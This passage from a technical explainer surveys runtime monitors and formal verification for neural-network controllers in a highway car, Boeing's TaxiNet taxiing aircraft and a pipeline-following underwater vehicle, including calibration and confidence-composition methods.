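| Brake | 0 m | 15 m |
| Hold speed | 20 m | 35 m |
| Accelerate | 50.6 m | 65.6 m |

At 50 m, the car may hold its speed or brake, but the monitor rejects acceleration. Below 15 m, the proof does not show that braking will be enough, so the guarantee applies only to cars that start with a sufficient gap. Prebet and colleagues also proved the reverse case, in which the neural car is in front and must avoid being hit from behind, but they tested the network only as the following car.

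The full monitor includes accelerations and clock values that the network neither receives nor sets. The researchers removed them and proved in KeYmaera X that the shorter formula is equivalent, assuming that the surrounding software, which the shorter formula does not check, converts the network's three outputs into the correct accelerations and manages the clock properly.

KeYmaera X took about three minutes to run all eight proofs for the case study, including the one for this simplification. T, b and the other constants are symbols in the proofs, so a manufacturer with different brakes could insert new values without a new proof. The reaction time and braking force may also vary during a trip, within their limits.

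### Replacing an action or choosing another

VeriPhy and Justified Speculative Control use the same formula but respond differently when the network's top-ranked action fails it. VeriPhy follows the Simplex pattern and hands that decision to a fallback, which here brakes. Justified Speculative Control also checks the other actions and selects the highest-ranked one that passes. Suppose the gap is 50 m and the network ranks accelerating first, holding speed second and braking third. Accelerating fails the formula but holding speed passes, so VeriPhy brakes and Justified Speculative Control holds speed.

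Bohrer and colleagues' VeriPhy software compiles such monitors into machine code. ModelPlex formulas use real numbers of unlimited precision, which a processor cannot represent, so VeriPhy replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and calculates with these bounds. If the bounds are too wide to show that an action is safe, the program uses the fallback. A chain of theorem provers connects the machine code to the original safety proof. Users still have to trust parts of this chain, including the solvers for real arithmetic and the separation between the monitor's memory and the untrusted controller's.

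Prebet and colleagues tested both methods on a network they had trained in highway-env, an open-source driving simulator. In the default setting, the car in front follows a standard traffic model and rarely brakes hard. In the harder setting, the car in front makes emergency stops and the neural car has the weakest brakes permitted. Each test consisted of 1,000 runs, all starting with enough distance for braking to prevent a crash.

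In the harder setting, the unmonitored network crashed in 99.6% of the runs and earned an average reward of 5.44. With either monitoring method, there were no crashes and the average reward was 16.47. Monitoring probably raised the average reward because a crash ends a run and stops it from earning more. In the default setting, where the network alone scored 17.63, Justified Speculative Control matched the best score without a crash.

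The freedom to choose another action made little difference in the harder setting. Justified Speculative Control held speed in 6.3% of time steps and VeriPhy never did, yet their rewards were the same. That freedom may matter more for a controller with many actions, or where braking disrupts other traffic.

With no crashes in 1,000 independent runs, the true crash rate for starts of the same kind could still be up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The researchers had to reduce the traffic density to find enough suitable starts. The tests therefore provide no evidence about a car that cuts in and leaves too little room to brake, a case the single-lane model also excludes.

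Engineers can also use the monitor during training. Platzer reports that early feedback about unsafe actions speeds up learning considerably, because the monitor flags an unsafe action immediately, whereas a crash comes later and doesn't show which decision caused it. However, the network may come to depend on the monitor's corrections.

### Verifying the network in advance

The same formula can serve as a specification for the network. For the car on a line, the network must output a velocity v⁺ that satisfies p + Tv⁺ > 0 whenever p > 0. If a proof shows that this holds for every input, the controller monitor is unnecessary. The highway formula contains squared speeds and many alternatives, which most network verifiers cannot handle, so the researchers used their own tool, NCubeV.

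NCubeV found that the network was unsafe, returning 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. Each region is a set of inputs for which the network's action violates the formula. The researchers ran the simulator from a representative input in each region. This produced 538 crashes in the default setting and 3,593 with a braking car in front, and braking would have prevented all of them.

They then trained a smaller network with two layers of 16 neurons. This time cars began emergency stops with a probability of 15% at each decision, and 80% of the starting positions satisfied the invariant. The new network completed 1,000 runs behind a braking car without a crash and earned a reward of 16.08, but NCubeV still found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in the default setting and 8,713 with a braking car in front.

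The monitored network's clean record is better supported, because each accepted action also satisfied a formula derived from a proof. The monitor worked with a network that offline verification had rejected, and it would need no change if that network were retrained. But verification adds no work during driving and suits systems with no obvious fallback. It also revealed that the training had included too few emergency stops. The 3.6 hours covered a complete list of failures, which usually takes longer than proving a safe network safe, but the time grows exponentially with network size.

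### Where the simulator departed from the proof

The first mismatch was in the meaning of "brake". In the written specification, braking always reduces the speed of a moving car. The networks supplied with the case study raised or lowered a target speed, and a separate controller adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the "brake" action lowered the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerated. A monitor that classified actions by their labels would have approved this one as the safest available. Prebet and colleagues avoided the problem by training new networks that command acceleration directly.

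The simulator's physics also differed from the model used in the proof. Justified Speculative Control is supposed to enforce the formula only while a model monitor confirms that the surroundings behave as the proof assumes. In early experiments, the simulator departed from the model so often that this rule would have switched off the protection in most situations. The researchers therefore relaxed the monitor to check only whether the current state satisfied the invariant, instead of whether each movement was consistent with the model. They also had to widen the speed limits in this check because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside them.

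The relaxed monitor can raise an alarm too late. If the brakes are weaker than the proof assumes, a full model monitor could detect the difference in the first measurements after braking begins. The relaxed monitor raises no alarm until the gap is too short for the assumed brakes, and by then it is already too short for the real ones. No crashes occurred in these runs even though the simulator departed from the proof's model, but the proof does not guarantee the same result in other runs.

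In simulations of the second network, which ran without a monitor, the neural car sometimes crashed even when the researchers made it brake at once, although the proof implies that braking prevents a collision. This happened in 181 cases in the default setting and 40 with a braking car in front. These crashes occurred because the simulator moves each car at a fixed speed for a short step before updating the speed. With steps of 0.1 s, a car braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² travels 41 m instead of 40 m. With steps of 0.01 s, it travels 40.1 m. The car in front also travels too far, but the error is smaller if that car is slower, so the gap can shrink enough to cause a crash. With finer steps, these crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network's decisions remained.

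In an earlier experiment, described in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) measured how often such mismatches occur. They attached VeriPhy monitors to a car in the AirSim simulator, whose physics is more detailed than their model. The car had to follow a planned path to within 1 m. Conventional automatic controllers failed the controller monitor in 0.1 to 4.7% of checks. They failed the model monitor in about 4% of checks on the best combination of track and controller, and in 66% on a fast track with long curves. The car never violated the safety condition, but on the fast track the proof's guarantee did not apply most of the time, so the car's safety there came from the controllers and the fallback braking.

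The highway tests also did not use the verified compiler. Prebet and colleagues wrote their VeriPhy monitor in Python, so a coding or rounding error could have invalidated its connection to the proof. The results support the formula and the decision to override the network, but the tests did not cover the machine code that VeriPhy would produce.

### The cost of a check

Prebet and colleagues did not measure the time per check, the memory or the processor load, so the overhead of monitoring the highway car is unknown. It is probably small, because one check needs only two squared speeds, a few multiplications and divisions, and a comparison. The check uses only current values and constants, and the work does not grow with the size of the network. Justified Speculative Control may have to repeat the check for each of the three actions. VeriPhy's compiled version would need at least twice as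 much arithmetic, because it calculates two bounds for every number.

Formulas for other systems can be much larger. Mitsch and Platzer also give no time per check, but they count the operators in each finished monitor. The monitor for a train controller with sensor errors had 206. The monitor for a robot that avoids obstacles had 275 when only the robot's motors were inexact, and 10,980 when its sensors were inexact, partly because the software that shortens the formula timed out. Removing the unmeasured variables from that last formula, which is done before deployment, took 19 minutes.

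The time per check also affects what the formula permits, because T has to cover the whole interval between two decisions, including the time the network and the monitor need. If a slower computer requires a larger T, the required gap is also larger.

All these checks also need the positions and speeds of both cars. The simulator supplies them as numbers, but a real vehicle may have to estimate them from camera images with another neural network.

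## A taxiing aircraft whose vision network cannot be verified

Boeing developed TaxiNet, a neural network, for an experimental taxiing system. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error, which is its distance in metres from the centre line of the taxiway or runway, and its heading error, which is its angle to that line in degrees. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft back towards the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and must not turn more than 35° away from it.

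TaxiNet became a shared test case in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, and several groups built monitors for it between 2020 and 2023. One group calculated which sequences of network outputs are safe, another used simulations to learn when the network tends to fail, and a third compared the network's outputs with readings from other sensors.

### The half of the proof that nobody can supply

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, divide the system in two. M₁ contains the controller and a model of how the aircraft moves. M₂ contains the camera and TaxiNet. P is the safety property, here the two limits on distance and angle. Assume-guarantee reasoning joins separate proofs about the two halves:

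if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies P. "True" stands for no assumption, and ∥ means that the two halves run together.

A model checker, a program that explores every state of a finite model, can prove ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩. Proving ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ would require showing that TaxiNet's outputs satisfy A for every picture the camera could take, in any light and weather and on any surface. The network has 24 layers and reads colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, and nobody has a mathematical description of all the possible images. The claim about M₂ therefore remains unproved, so the researchers monitor A during operation.

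*Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed this for ordinary software. Under a contract A ⇒ G, the guarantee G holds as long as the assumption A does. The monitor adds ¬A ⇒ Alarm, so that an alarm is raised if A fails. The paper's example was a program that calculates journey length from GPS points, entered one per line. The monitor read the values only after a standard input library had processed them, which limited what it could detect. In one version of the program, a sensor upgrade that added altitude to each point would soon cause an alarm. In another, removing the line breaks made the program read only the first point and calculate a wrong distance, and the monitor raised no alarm.

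### Computing the weakest assumption

Sokolsky and colleagues started from an assumption that engineers had written, but Păsăreanu and colleagues compute theirs from M₁ and P. The assumption must exclude every sequence of estimates that could make M₁ unsafe, but excluding harmless sequences causes false alarms. They therefore look for the weakest assumption, which a perception system satisfies if and only if M₁ is safe when combined with that system.

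Their algorithm adapts one that Păsăreanu and two colleagues published in 2002 for software components. It works on finite models made of states and labelled steps between them:

1. Compose M₁ with an error automaton, which follows the aircraft's behaviour and enters a state called "err" when P fails. TaxiNet is absent from this model, so any estimate can occur at any time, however wrong.
2. Hide the actions that the monitor will not observe. The steps stay in the model but lose their labels.
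3. Determinise the result. After hiding, the same observations can lead to several different states. The algorithm merges those states into one set, and if any member of the set is err, the whole set becomes err.
4. Complete the model. If an action is missing from some state because M₁ can never perform it there, the algorithm adds a step to a "sink" state that permits everything afterwards.
5. Remove err and every step that leads to it. The remaining model is the assumption.

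The 2023 algorithm adds an operation between hiding and determinising. If a hidden step or an update of the aircraft's position leads to err, the state before that step or update also becomes err. Once the controller has issued a bad command, TaxiNet can't stop the aircraft from moving, so the assumption has to exclude the estimate that caused the command. When the assumption serves as a monitor, the engineers keep err and trigger the alarm when the monitor enters it.

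### Three estimates, one command

The smallest model divides the aircraft's distance from the line into three intervals: left (more than 2.7 m left), centre and right. It also has three headings: left, straight and right. TaxiNet can therefore give nine different estimates, but the controller has only three commands.

| Command | Estimates that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Go straight | centre, straight; left, pointing right; right, pointing left |
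| Turn right | left, straight; left, pointing left; centre, pointing left |
| Turn left | right, straight; right, pointing right; centre, pointing right |

An aircraft that is left of the line and pointing right is already on its way back, so the controller lets it continue.

The run starts with the aircraft centred and pointing straight ahead. If TaxiNet returns any of the three estimates in the top row, the controller steers straight ahead and the aircraft stays on the line. Two of those estimates are wrong, but the monitor accepts all three and remains in its initial state.

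In the following run, every estimate is wrong:

| Step | Aircraft in the model | TaxiNet's estimate | Command | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | centre, straight | right, pointing left | go straight | accepts |
| 2 | centre, straight | centre, pointing left | turn right | accepts |
| 3 | right, pointing right | right, straight | turn left | accepts |
| 4 | right, straight | centre, straight | go straight | accepts |
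| 5 | right, straight | centre, pointing left | turn right | alarm |

The estimates at steps 2 and 5 are the same, but the resulting turn takes the aircraft to the right side of the taxiway at step 2 and would take it off the edge at step 5. The monitor raises the alarm when it receives the estimate, before the controller acts on it.

It can do this without measuring the position because it in effect calculates the position from the sequence of commands. It encodes where the aircraft started, which command follows each estimate, and where each command leads in the model. Its seven states correspond to the seven combinations of distance and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. Like the highway formula, it is a reactive monitor.

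This method also makes the monitor's guarantee depend on the aircraft moving exactly as modelled. If a crosswind pushes the aircraft sideways, the monitor continues from the wrong position and has no measurement that would reveal the error. A ModelPlex model monitor could check the highway car's movement separately, but the taxiing monitor has no such check.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also derive requirements for single images. For example, when the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, TaxiNet must return one of the three estimates that lead to a left turn. This requirement is less strict than demanding the correct answer, and engineers can test it on single images without running the whole system. The industry partner has used these requirements to help specify the network.

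### What the monitor loses by receiving only estimates

The algorithm can also produce an assumption about both the estimates and the aircraft's true positions. A monitor could rarely use this assumption, because the system relies on TaxiNet when it has no better measurement of the aircraft's position. The researchers therefore hide the true positions in the algorithm's second step, so that the monitor needs only the estimates.

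This monitor is never more permissive than one that also receives the positions, and it is often stricter. Suppose the aircraft starts with a straight heading in either the centre or the right-hand interval. A right turn is safe from the centre but takes the aircraft off the taxiway from the right-hand interval. A monitor that receives the true position would reject the turn only from the right-hand interval. Without the position, determinising puts both outcomes into one set, and the monitor rejects the turn in both cases because that set contains err.

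The uncertainty can leave no safe estimate. An aircraft on the right and pointing right must turn left, while one on the left and pointing left must turn right. If the monitor cannot tell these two starting states apart, every command is unsafe in at least one of them. No estimate then satisfies the assumption, so no monitor based on estimates alone can guarantee safety.

The monitor loses nothing in the three-interval example, because the starting position is fixed and each command has only one outcome. Păsăreanu and colleagues also describe a version of the aircraft model with a range of starting positions, where such a loss can occur. They suggest using a second sensor where one can supply the true position.

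### Size and cost

The researchers repeated the calculation with finer divisions of the distance, on a MacBook Air.

| Distance intervals | States in M₁ | States in the monitor | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

Each additional interval adds three states to the monitor, one for each heading, while M₁ grows much faster. The largest calculation needed about 132 MB of memory. With 101 intervals, each covers about 16 cm of the taxiway, and TaxiNet can produce 303 different estimates.

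This computation is done once, before deployment. Păsăreanu and colleagues did not time the finished monitor, but each check only has to look up the next state from the current state and the new estimate. A full table for the largest version has 301 × 303 = 91,203 entries, or about 180 kB at two bytes each. The computation before deployment and the resources needed at run time both depend on how detailed the aircraft model is, not on the size of the neural network, and the researchers expect the number of states to become a problem for larger systems.

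### How often the alarm would sound

A monitor that stops the aircraft at the first doubtful estimate could be safe but stop it too often to be useful. To find out how restrictive their monitor was, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured how often TaxiNet confused one interval with another on 11,108 images from the industry partner. They then used PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, to calculate the chance of an alarm within a given number of steps.

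PRISM confirmed that the monitored system never exceeded either safety limit. This shows that the researchers derived the monitor correctly, but it is not independent evidence about a real aircraft, because PRISM used the same model of the aircraft's movement as the algorithm.

As the run lengthened, the chance of an alarm approached 1 for both tested networks, though much more slowly for the more accurate one. The same would happen with any network that has at least a fixed chance p > 0 of producing an unsafe sequence in every block of steps. The chance of no alarm in n blocks is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

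According to the error rates printed with the monitor's code, when the aircraft is straight, the network gives the right heading in 67.5% of cases and "pointing left" in 30.4%. Multiplying the rates along each path through the three-interval model gives about an 8% chance that the alarm sounds by the second estimate and about a 49% chance by the tenth, so a network this inaccurate would keep stopping the aircraft.

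All of these alarms are correct within this small model, because the next command would have broken a limit. Many of them might be false on a real taxiway, since the model moves the aircraft a whole interval, up to about 5 m, after a single wrong turn. *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a talk by Păsăreanu, reports average network errors of 1.185 m and 7.86°, well inside the limits.

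The calculation also treats errors at successive steps as independent. A shadow or a long skid mark can cause the network to err in picture after picture, so real errors may come in groups, and the true curve could lie above or below the calculated one. It is also a simplification to end the modelled run as soon as an alarm is raised, because a real aircraft would then have only one step in which to stop.

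The companion study *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) tried to reduce the errors themselves with a check inside the network. A tool, Prophecy, learned the check's rules from patterns of neuron activity that accompany wrong answers. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed. In Păsăreanu's talk, repeated failures of the check lead to an abort, such as handing control to the pilot. This approach gives a probability that the aircraft stays within its limits, and that probability is only as good as the sample of images, whereas the assumption monitor's guarantee needs no image data.

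### Learning when the network fails

VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, has a monitor that uses the surrounding conditions, rather than TaxiNet's outputs, to predict whether the network is likely to steer badly.

In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) used Scenic, a programming language for generating random scenes, to describe the possible conditions. The time ranged from 6 am to 6 pm, and it rained in a third of the scenes. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centre line, up to 2,000 m along the runway and at an angle of up to 30°. They then ran 500 simulations in X-Plane with the network in control. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 m of the centre line in 10 seconds and stay there.

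They cut these runs into short segments to make training data, and labelled each segment by what happened later. The label skips five time steps and is positive if the requirement held in at least eight of the ten steps after those. They then trained a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the data, to predict the label. The tree is a predictive monitor whose horizon starts five steps ahead, to leave time for the fallback.

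The researchers recommend leaving the camera images and TaxiNet's outputs out of the monitor's inputs, since a monitor should not depend on the data it is supposed to check. Their first monitor received only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. It raised far fewer in heavy cloud, when there was no shadow.

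Even with this monitor, the aircraft left the runway in many simulations, often near the markers 1,000 feet down the runway, where black skid marks covered the centre line. A second monitor also received information about skid marks over the last ten steps. After ten steps on a marked stretch, it switched to a simple controller that imitated a human pilot, and returned control to TaxiNet when the stretch ended. A real aircraft would need a sensor or an up-to-date map to supply this information.

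The skid marks show the main weakness of a learned monitor, which is that it cannot respond to a cause of failure missing from its inputs, so more simulations would not have helped the first monitor. The guarantee is also only statistical. With enough data, the method should with high probability produce a monitor that is right on most runs, provided that real conditions resemble the simulated ones. Torfah and colleagues weighted the training towards false alarms to miss fewer dangerous situations. They give example runs but no rates for either kind of error. Their tool does not cover installing the monitors on a real aircraft's computer.

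Engineers can also use the same simulations to improve the network instead of monitoring it. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI to search for failures, diagnose them and retrain the network. Torfah and colleagues report that the retraining removed the harmful effect of shadows. An engineer who learns from a monitor that the network fails on clear afternoons may therefore be able to retrain the network and stop using the monitor.

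### Other sensors and a safe stop

Collins Aerospace did not try to characterise the network's mistakes. Its engineers measured the aircraft's distance from the centre line in other ways and intervened when the aircraft itself was in danger. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

- A GPS monitor calculates the distance by adding up measured velocities. The system prefers this estimate when GPS is available.
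- A computer-vision monitor finds the centre line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS fails or becomes less accurate than vision, and it also corrects the GPS position.
- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate. The system uses it when neither GPS nor vision is available.
- A confidence monitor judges whether the current image resembles TaxiNet's training data. It helps to decide when the aircraft may resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

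A selector chooses the most reliable estimate of the distance, and a contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. This decision depends on where the aircraft is now and where it would come to rest, so it accounts for the stopping distance that the assumption monitor's model omits. Slowing down shortens that distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

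The engineers tested the system with networks they had deliberately trained badly. One, trained only on morning images, had to taxi the aircraft at 4 pm, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to taxi it at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) concludes that the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the network. The demonstrations support this for the defects the engineers chose, but they are too few to give a failure rate.

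The decision logic has the strongest guarantee. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that the code was correct, and used the AGREE tool to verify assume-guarantee contracts between the components. These proofs don't cover the accuracy of the sensors, so the logic will choose between two wrong estimates if GPS and edge detection both give the wrong distance.

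DARPA (2020) said that teams from Berkeley, Collins and the company SGT had shown that their methods could "provably" improve an aircraft's safety on the ground. The word "provably" is fair for Collins's decision logic but too strong for a decision tree learned from 500 simulations.

Cofer himself asked whether engineers can always build monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because a centre line is easy to describe and an aircraft on the ground can stop. But if conventional sensors locate the line this well, the case for using a neural network is weaker. Cofer keeps the network for its performance, as in any Simplex design.

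### What has followed

Collins later applied run-time monitoring to avoiding other aircraft and moving storms in flight, again including a deliberately defective network. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) expected progress with small networks and with uses where a failure does little harm, but thought large vision networks would remain a challenge at the highest levels of assurance. The Berkeley work continued with road vehicles. Torfah, in *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*, describes improving monitors by searching for cases they get wrong, which addresses the problem of the missed skid marks more systematically.

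*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) returns to the claim about the camera and the network, analysing TaxiNet one scenario at a time with separate error rates for bright and dark conditions. A single average over all images can hide that the network is reliable in one kind of light and poor in another.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replace the camera with a small learned model that generates images from the vehicle's state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with a fixed range. A verifier can then check every image the model could produce within those ranges, along with the controller's response to it. For taxiing, they tested only how closely the generated images matched images from the simulator. They ran the full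 verification on a braking car. For more than 80% of the starting states with colour images, they either proved the state safe or found a failure in the same small region.

This comes closer to proving ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ than anyone could in 2023, but it moves the unproved assumption to the image model. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the generated images are faithful. The proof does not cover, for example, a kind of skid mark that the image model cannot generate.

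*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of monitor and applies them to vision-based landing. The first checks the operating conditions, as VerifAI's monitors do. The second rejects inputs unlike the training data, as Collins's confidence monitor was meant to do. The third looks for abnormal behaviour in the network's internal activity or outputs, as the Prophecy rules do. The weakest assumption fits this scheme only loosely, because it uses the network's outputs but accepts an abnormal one as long as the aircraft remains safe.

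Some newer vision systems estimate their own uncertainty, which TaxiNet did not. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a network that gives an expected error for each runway feature it detects. A consistency test adapted from GPS receivers then flags detections that do not fit the known shape of the runway. The test can work on a single image, without a model of how the aircraft moves, but it depends on the network's error estimates being realistic.

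*Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) points out that TaxiNet gives only an offset from the centre line and cannot determine where on the airport the aircraft is. The paper aims to calculate an absolute position, with a stated uncertainty, from camera images. With that position, a monitor would no longer have to rely entirely on the sequence of commands. But the position would also come from a camera, so the same shadow could cause errors in both it and TaxiNet's offset.

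## An underwater vehicle that estimates whether its proof still applies

The taxiing monitor inferred the aircraft's position from its commands, so a crosswind could make its verdicts wrong without warning. The same problem is hard to avoid underwater, where currents push a vehicle off course and murky water blurs its sonar. A team led from the University of Pennsylvania therefore built a monitor that estimates the probability that a safety proof's assumptions still hold, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Engineers can use that probability as an estimate of the chance that the vehicle will stay safe.

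The vehicle, another test case from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, follows a pipeline along the sea floor and inspects it for cracks. Its sonar looks sideways and works at distances of 10 to 50 m, so the vehicle must stay within those limits. A neural network steers it, issuing a command every two seconds. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) verify the system under explicit assumptions. For each assumption, they build a monitor that outputs a probability, and they combine these probabilities into a single confidence.

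### The assumptions behind the proof

The proof comes from a tool that computes every state the vehicle could reach under its neural controller. As Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues explain in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, such a proof depends on assumptions like these:

- A₁: the vehicle's true state lies in the region for which verification succeeded.
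- A₂: the vehicle moves as the model predicts, within an error limit.
- A₃: the measured distance to an obstacle is accurate within a limit.
- A₄: the measured distance and heading to the pipeline are accurate within a limit.
- A₅: the obstacle detector misses no obstacle.
- A₆: the detector reports no obstacle that isn't there.

A monitor that required all six at every moment would raise needless alarms. If the detector is reporting an obstacle, A₅ does not matter. If it is reporting none, A₃ and A₆ do not matter. The condition to monitor is therefore

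A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₄ ∧ [(detected ∧ A₃ ∧ A₆) ∨ (¬detected ∧ A₅)].

(The paper's printed formula has A₅ and A₆ the other way round, which contradicts its own explanation.)

The later experiments had no obstacles and needed only two monitors. For A₁, a particle filter keeps many guesses at the vehicle's distance and heading, moves each guess according to the motion model, and gives more weight to those that fit the sonar readings. Confidence in A₁ is the share of the weight that lies inside the verified region. For A₂, the ModelGuard tool tests whether the motion model is consistent with the last four observations, allowing for permitted sensor error.

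### Calibration error

A monitor is calibrated if its numbers match the frequencies. Among all the moments when it outputs 0.9, the assumption should hold in 90%. For a monitor with output M and an assumption A, the expected calibration error is the average mismatch:

ECE = E[ |Pr(A | M) − M| ].

Overconfidence leads to missed alarms and underconfidence to false ones, and ECE treats them alike. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore introduced the conservative calibration error, which is the largest overestimate at any output level p:

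CCE = max over p of [p − Pr(A | M = p)].

Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 at 60 moments, and the assumption holds at 48 of them, or 80%. It outputs 0.3 at 40 other moments, and the assumption holds at 20, or 50%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14. The CCE is 0.1, because only the 0.9 output was too high, by 0.1. A negative CCE means the monitor was too cautious at every level.

A well-calibrated monitor is not necessarily useful. In the example, the assumption held at 68 of 100 moments, so a monitor that always output 0.68 would have no calibration error, but it could never warn of anything. The researchers therefore also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

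Raw monitor outputs are often badly calibrated. Platt scaling, a standard correction, replaces an output m with

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · log(m/(1 − m)) + d)),

where c and d come from a set of runs with known outcomes. A weight λ determines how heavily the fitting penalises overconfidence. At λ = 0.5 it treats both kinds of error equally, and at λ = 0.8 it favours caution.

### From the assumptions to safety

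Even a perfect estimate of whether the assumptions hold would not be a perfect estimate of safety, because a vehicle can violate an assumption and come to no harm. The main theorem limits the resulting error. If M is the combined confidence, its expected calibration error with respect to safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃:

- e₁ is the largest probability that the real vehicle stays safe while behaving in a way that the model cannot produce.
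- e₂ is the largest probability that it stays safe while behaving in a way that the model can produce but the assumptions exclude.
- e₃ is the calibration error of M with respect to the assumptions.

Safe outcomes count as errors when the model or the assumptions have failed, because the monitor's confidence drops in those conditions and a safe outcome makes that low confidence misleading. The proof follows the same reasoning. The assumptions are sufficient for safety, so the chance of safety is at least the chance that the assumptions hold. The two differ by the probability that the vehicle is safe although the assumptions have failed, which is at most e₁ + e₂.

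The bound on overconfidence is simpler. The gap can only make M too cautious, so the CCE for safety is no larger than the CCE for the assumptions, whatever e₁ and e₂ are. A crude model therefore causes false alarms but does not add missed alarms, as long as the monitors detect when the model fails.

In the experiments, when the assumptions failed, the underwater vehicle still stayed safe in 6% of cases. The combined monitor's error with respect to the assumptions was 0.11, so its error with respect to safety should be no more than about 0.17. The measured safety error was 0.11.

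### Multiplying two confidences

If the vehicle is in the verified region with probability 0.9 and follows the motion model with probability 0.8, the natural estimate of the probability that both hold is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This is exact only if the two assumptions are independent. The probability could be as high as 0.8 if a single cause tends to break both at once, and it is 0.7 if they never fail at the same time. The range widens at lower confidences. If each assumption holds with probability 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the true value could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

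When assumptions must all hold, a shared cause of failure therefore makes the product of their probabilities too low, which produces false alarms. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest instead that assuming independence is conservative unless the violations share a cause. Their warning about shared causes is correct for redundant parts, where one working part is enough. If two sonars each work with probability 0.9 and fail independently, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, but it is only 0.9 if every failure comes from murky water that blinds both.

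The theorems for the product cover only two monitors. They require the two assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known, and the combined confidence to add nothing to what each monitor already indicates about its own assumption. The researchers found that the independence condition was approximately true in their studies. The proven limit on overconfidence is loose, because it allows the product to be too high by as much as 0.25 even when both monitors are perfectly calibrated.

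They compared the product of the confidences with several alternatives. A weighted average can hide a failure. With equal weights, confidences of 0.95 and 0.1 average to about 0.5, even though one assumption has almost certainly failed. Logistic regression and a Bayesian estimate learn from data how to combine the confidences, but they need runs in which both monitors were working together. The product lets separate teams develop and calibrate their own monitors.

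### The pipeline runs

The tests used a detailed simulator instead of a real vehicle. Each run began with the vehicle 12 to 22 m from the pipe and heading towards it, so it had to turn sharply to stay at least 10 m away. Some starting positions lay outside the verified region, which violated A₁. Each run also had a 33% chance that a fin would stick and limit the turn, which violated A₂. The team collected 194 runs and made a prediction for each of the first 20 seconds of every run, 3,880 in all. A prediction counted as safe if the vehicle then stayed between 10 and 50 m from the pipe for the next 30 seconds.

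That makes the combined monitor predictive, with a horizon of 30 seconds, although it simulates nothing ahead of time. The verification already covers those 30 seconds, and the monitor estimates whether the verification result applies.

The table shows averages over 20 random splits of the data, half for calibration and half for testing, with λ = 0.5. It also includes the second study, which used a small car on a hill.

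| Confidence used to predict safety | AUC, vehicle | ECE, vehicle | AUC, car | ECE, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Motion-model monitor alone | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

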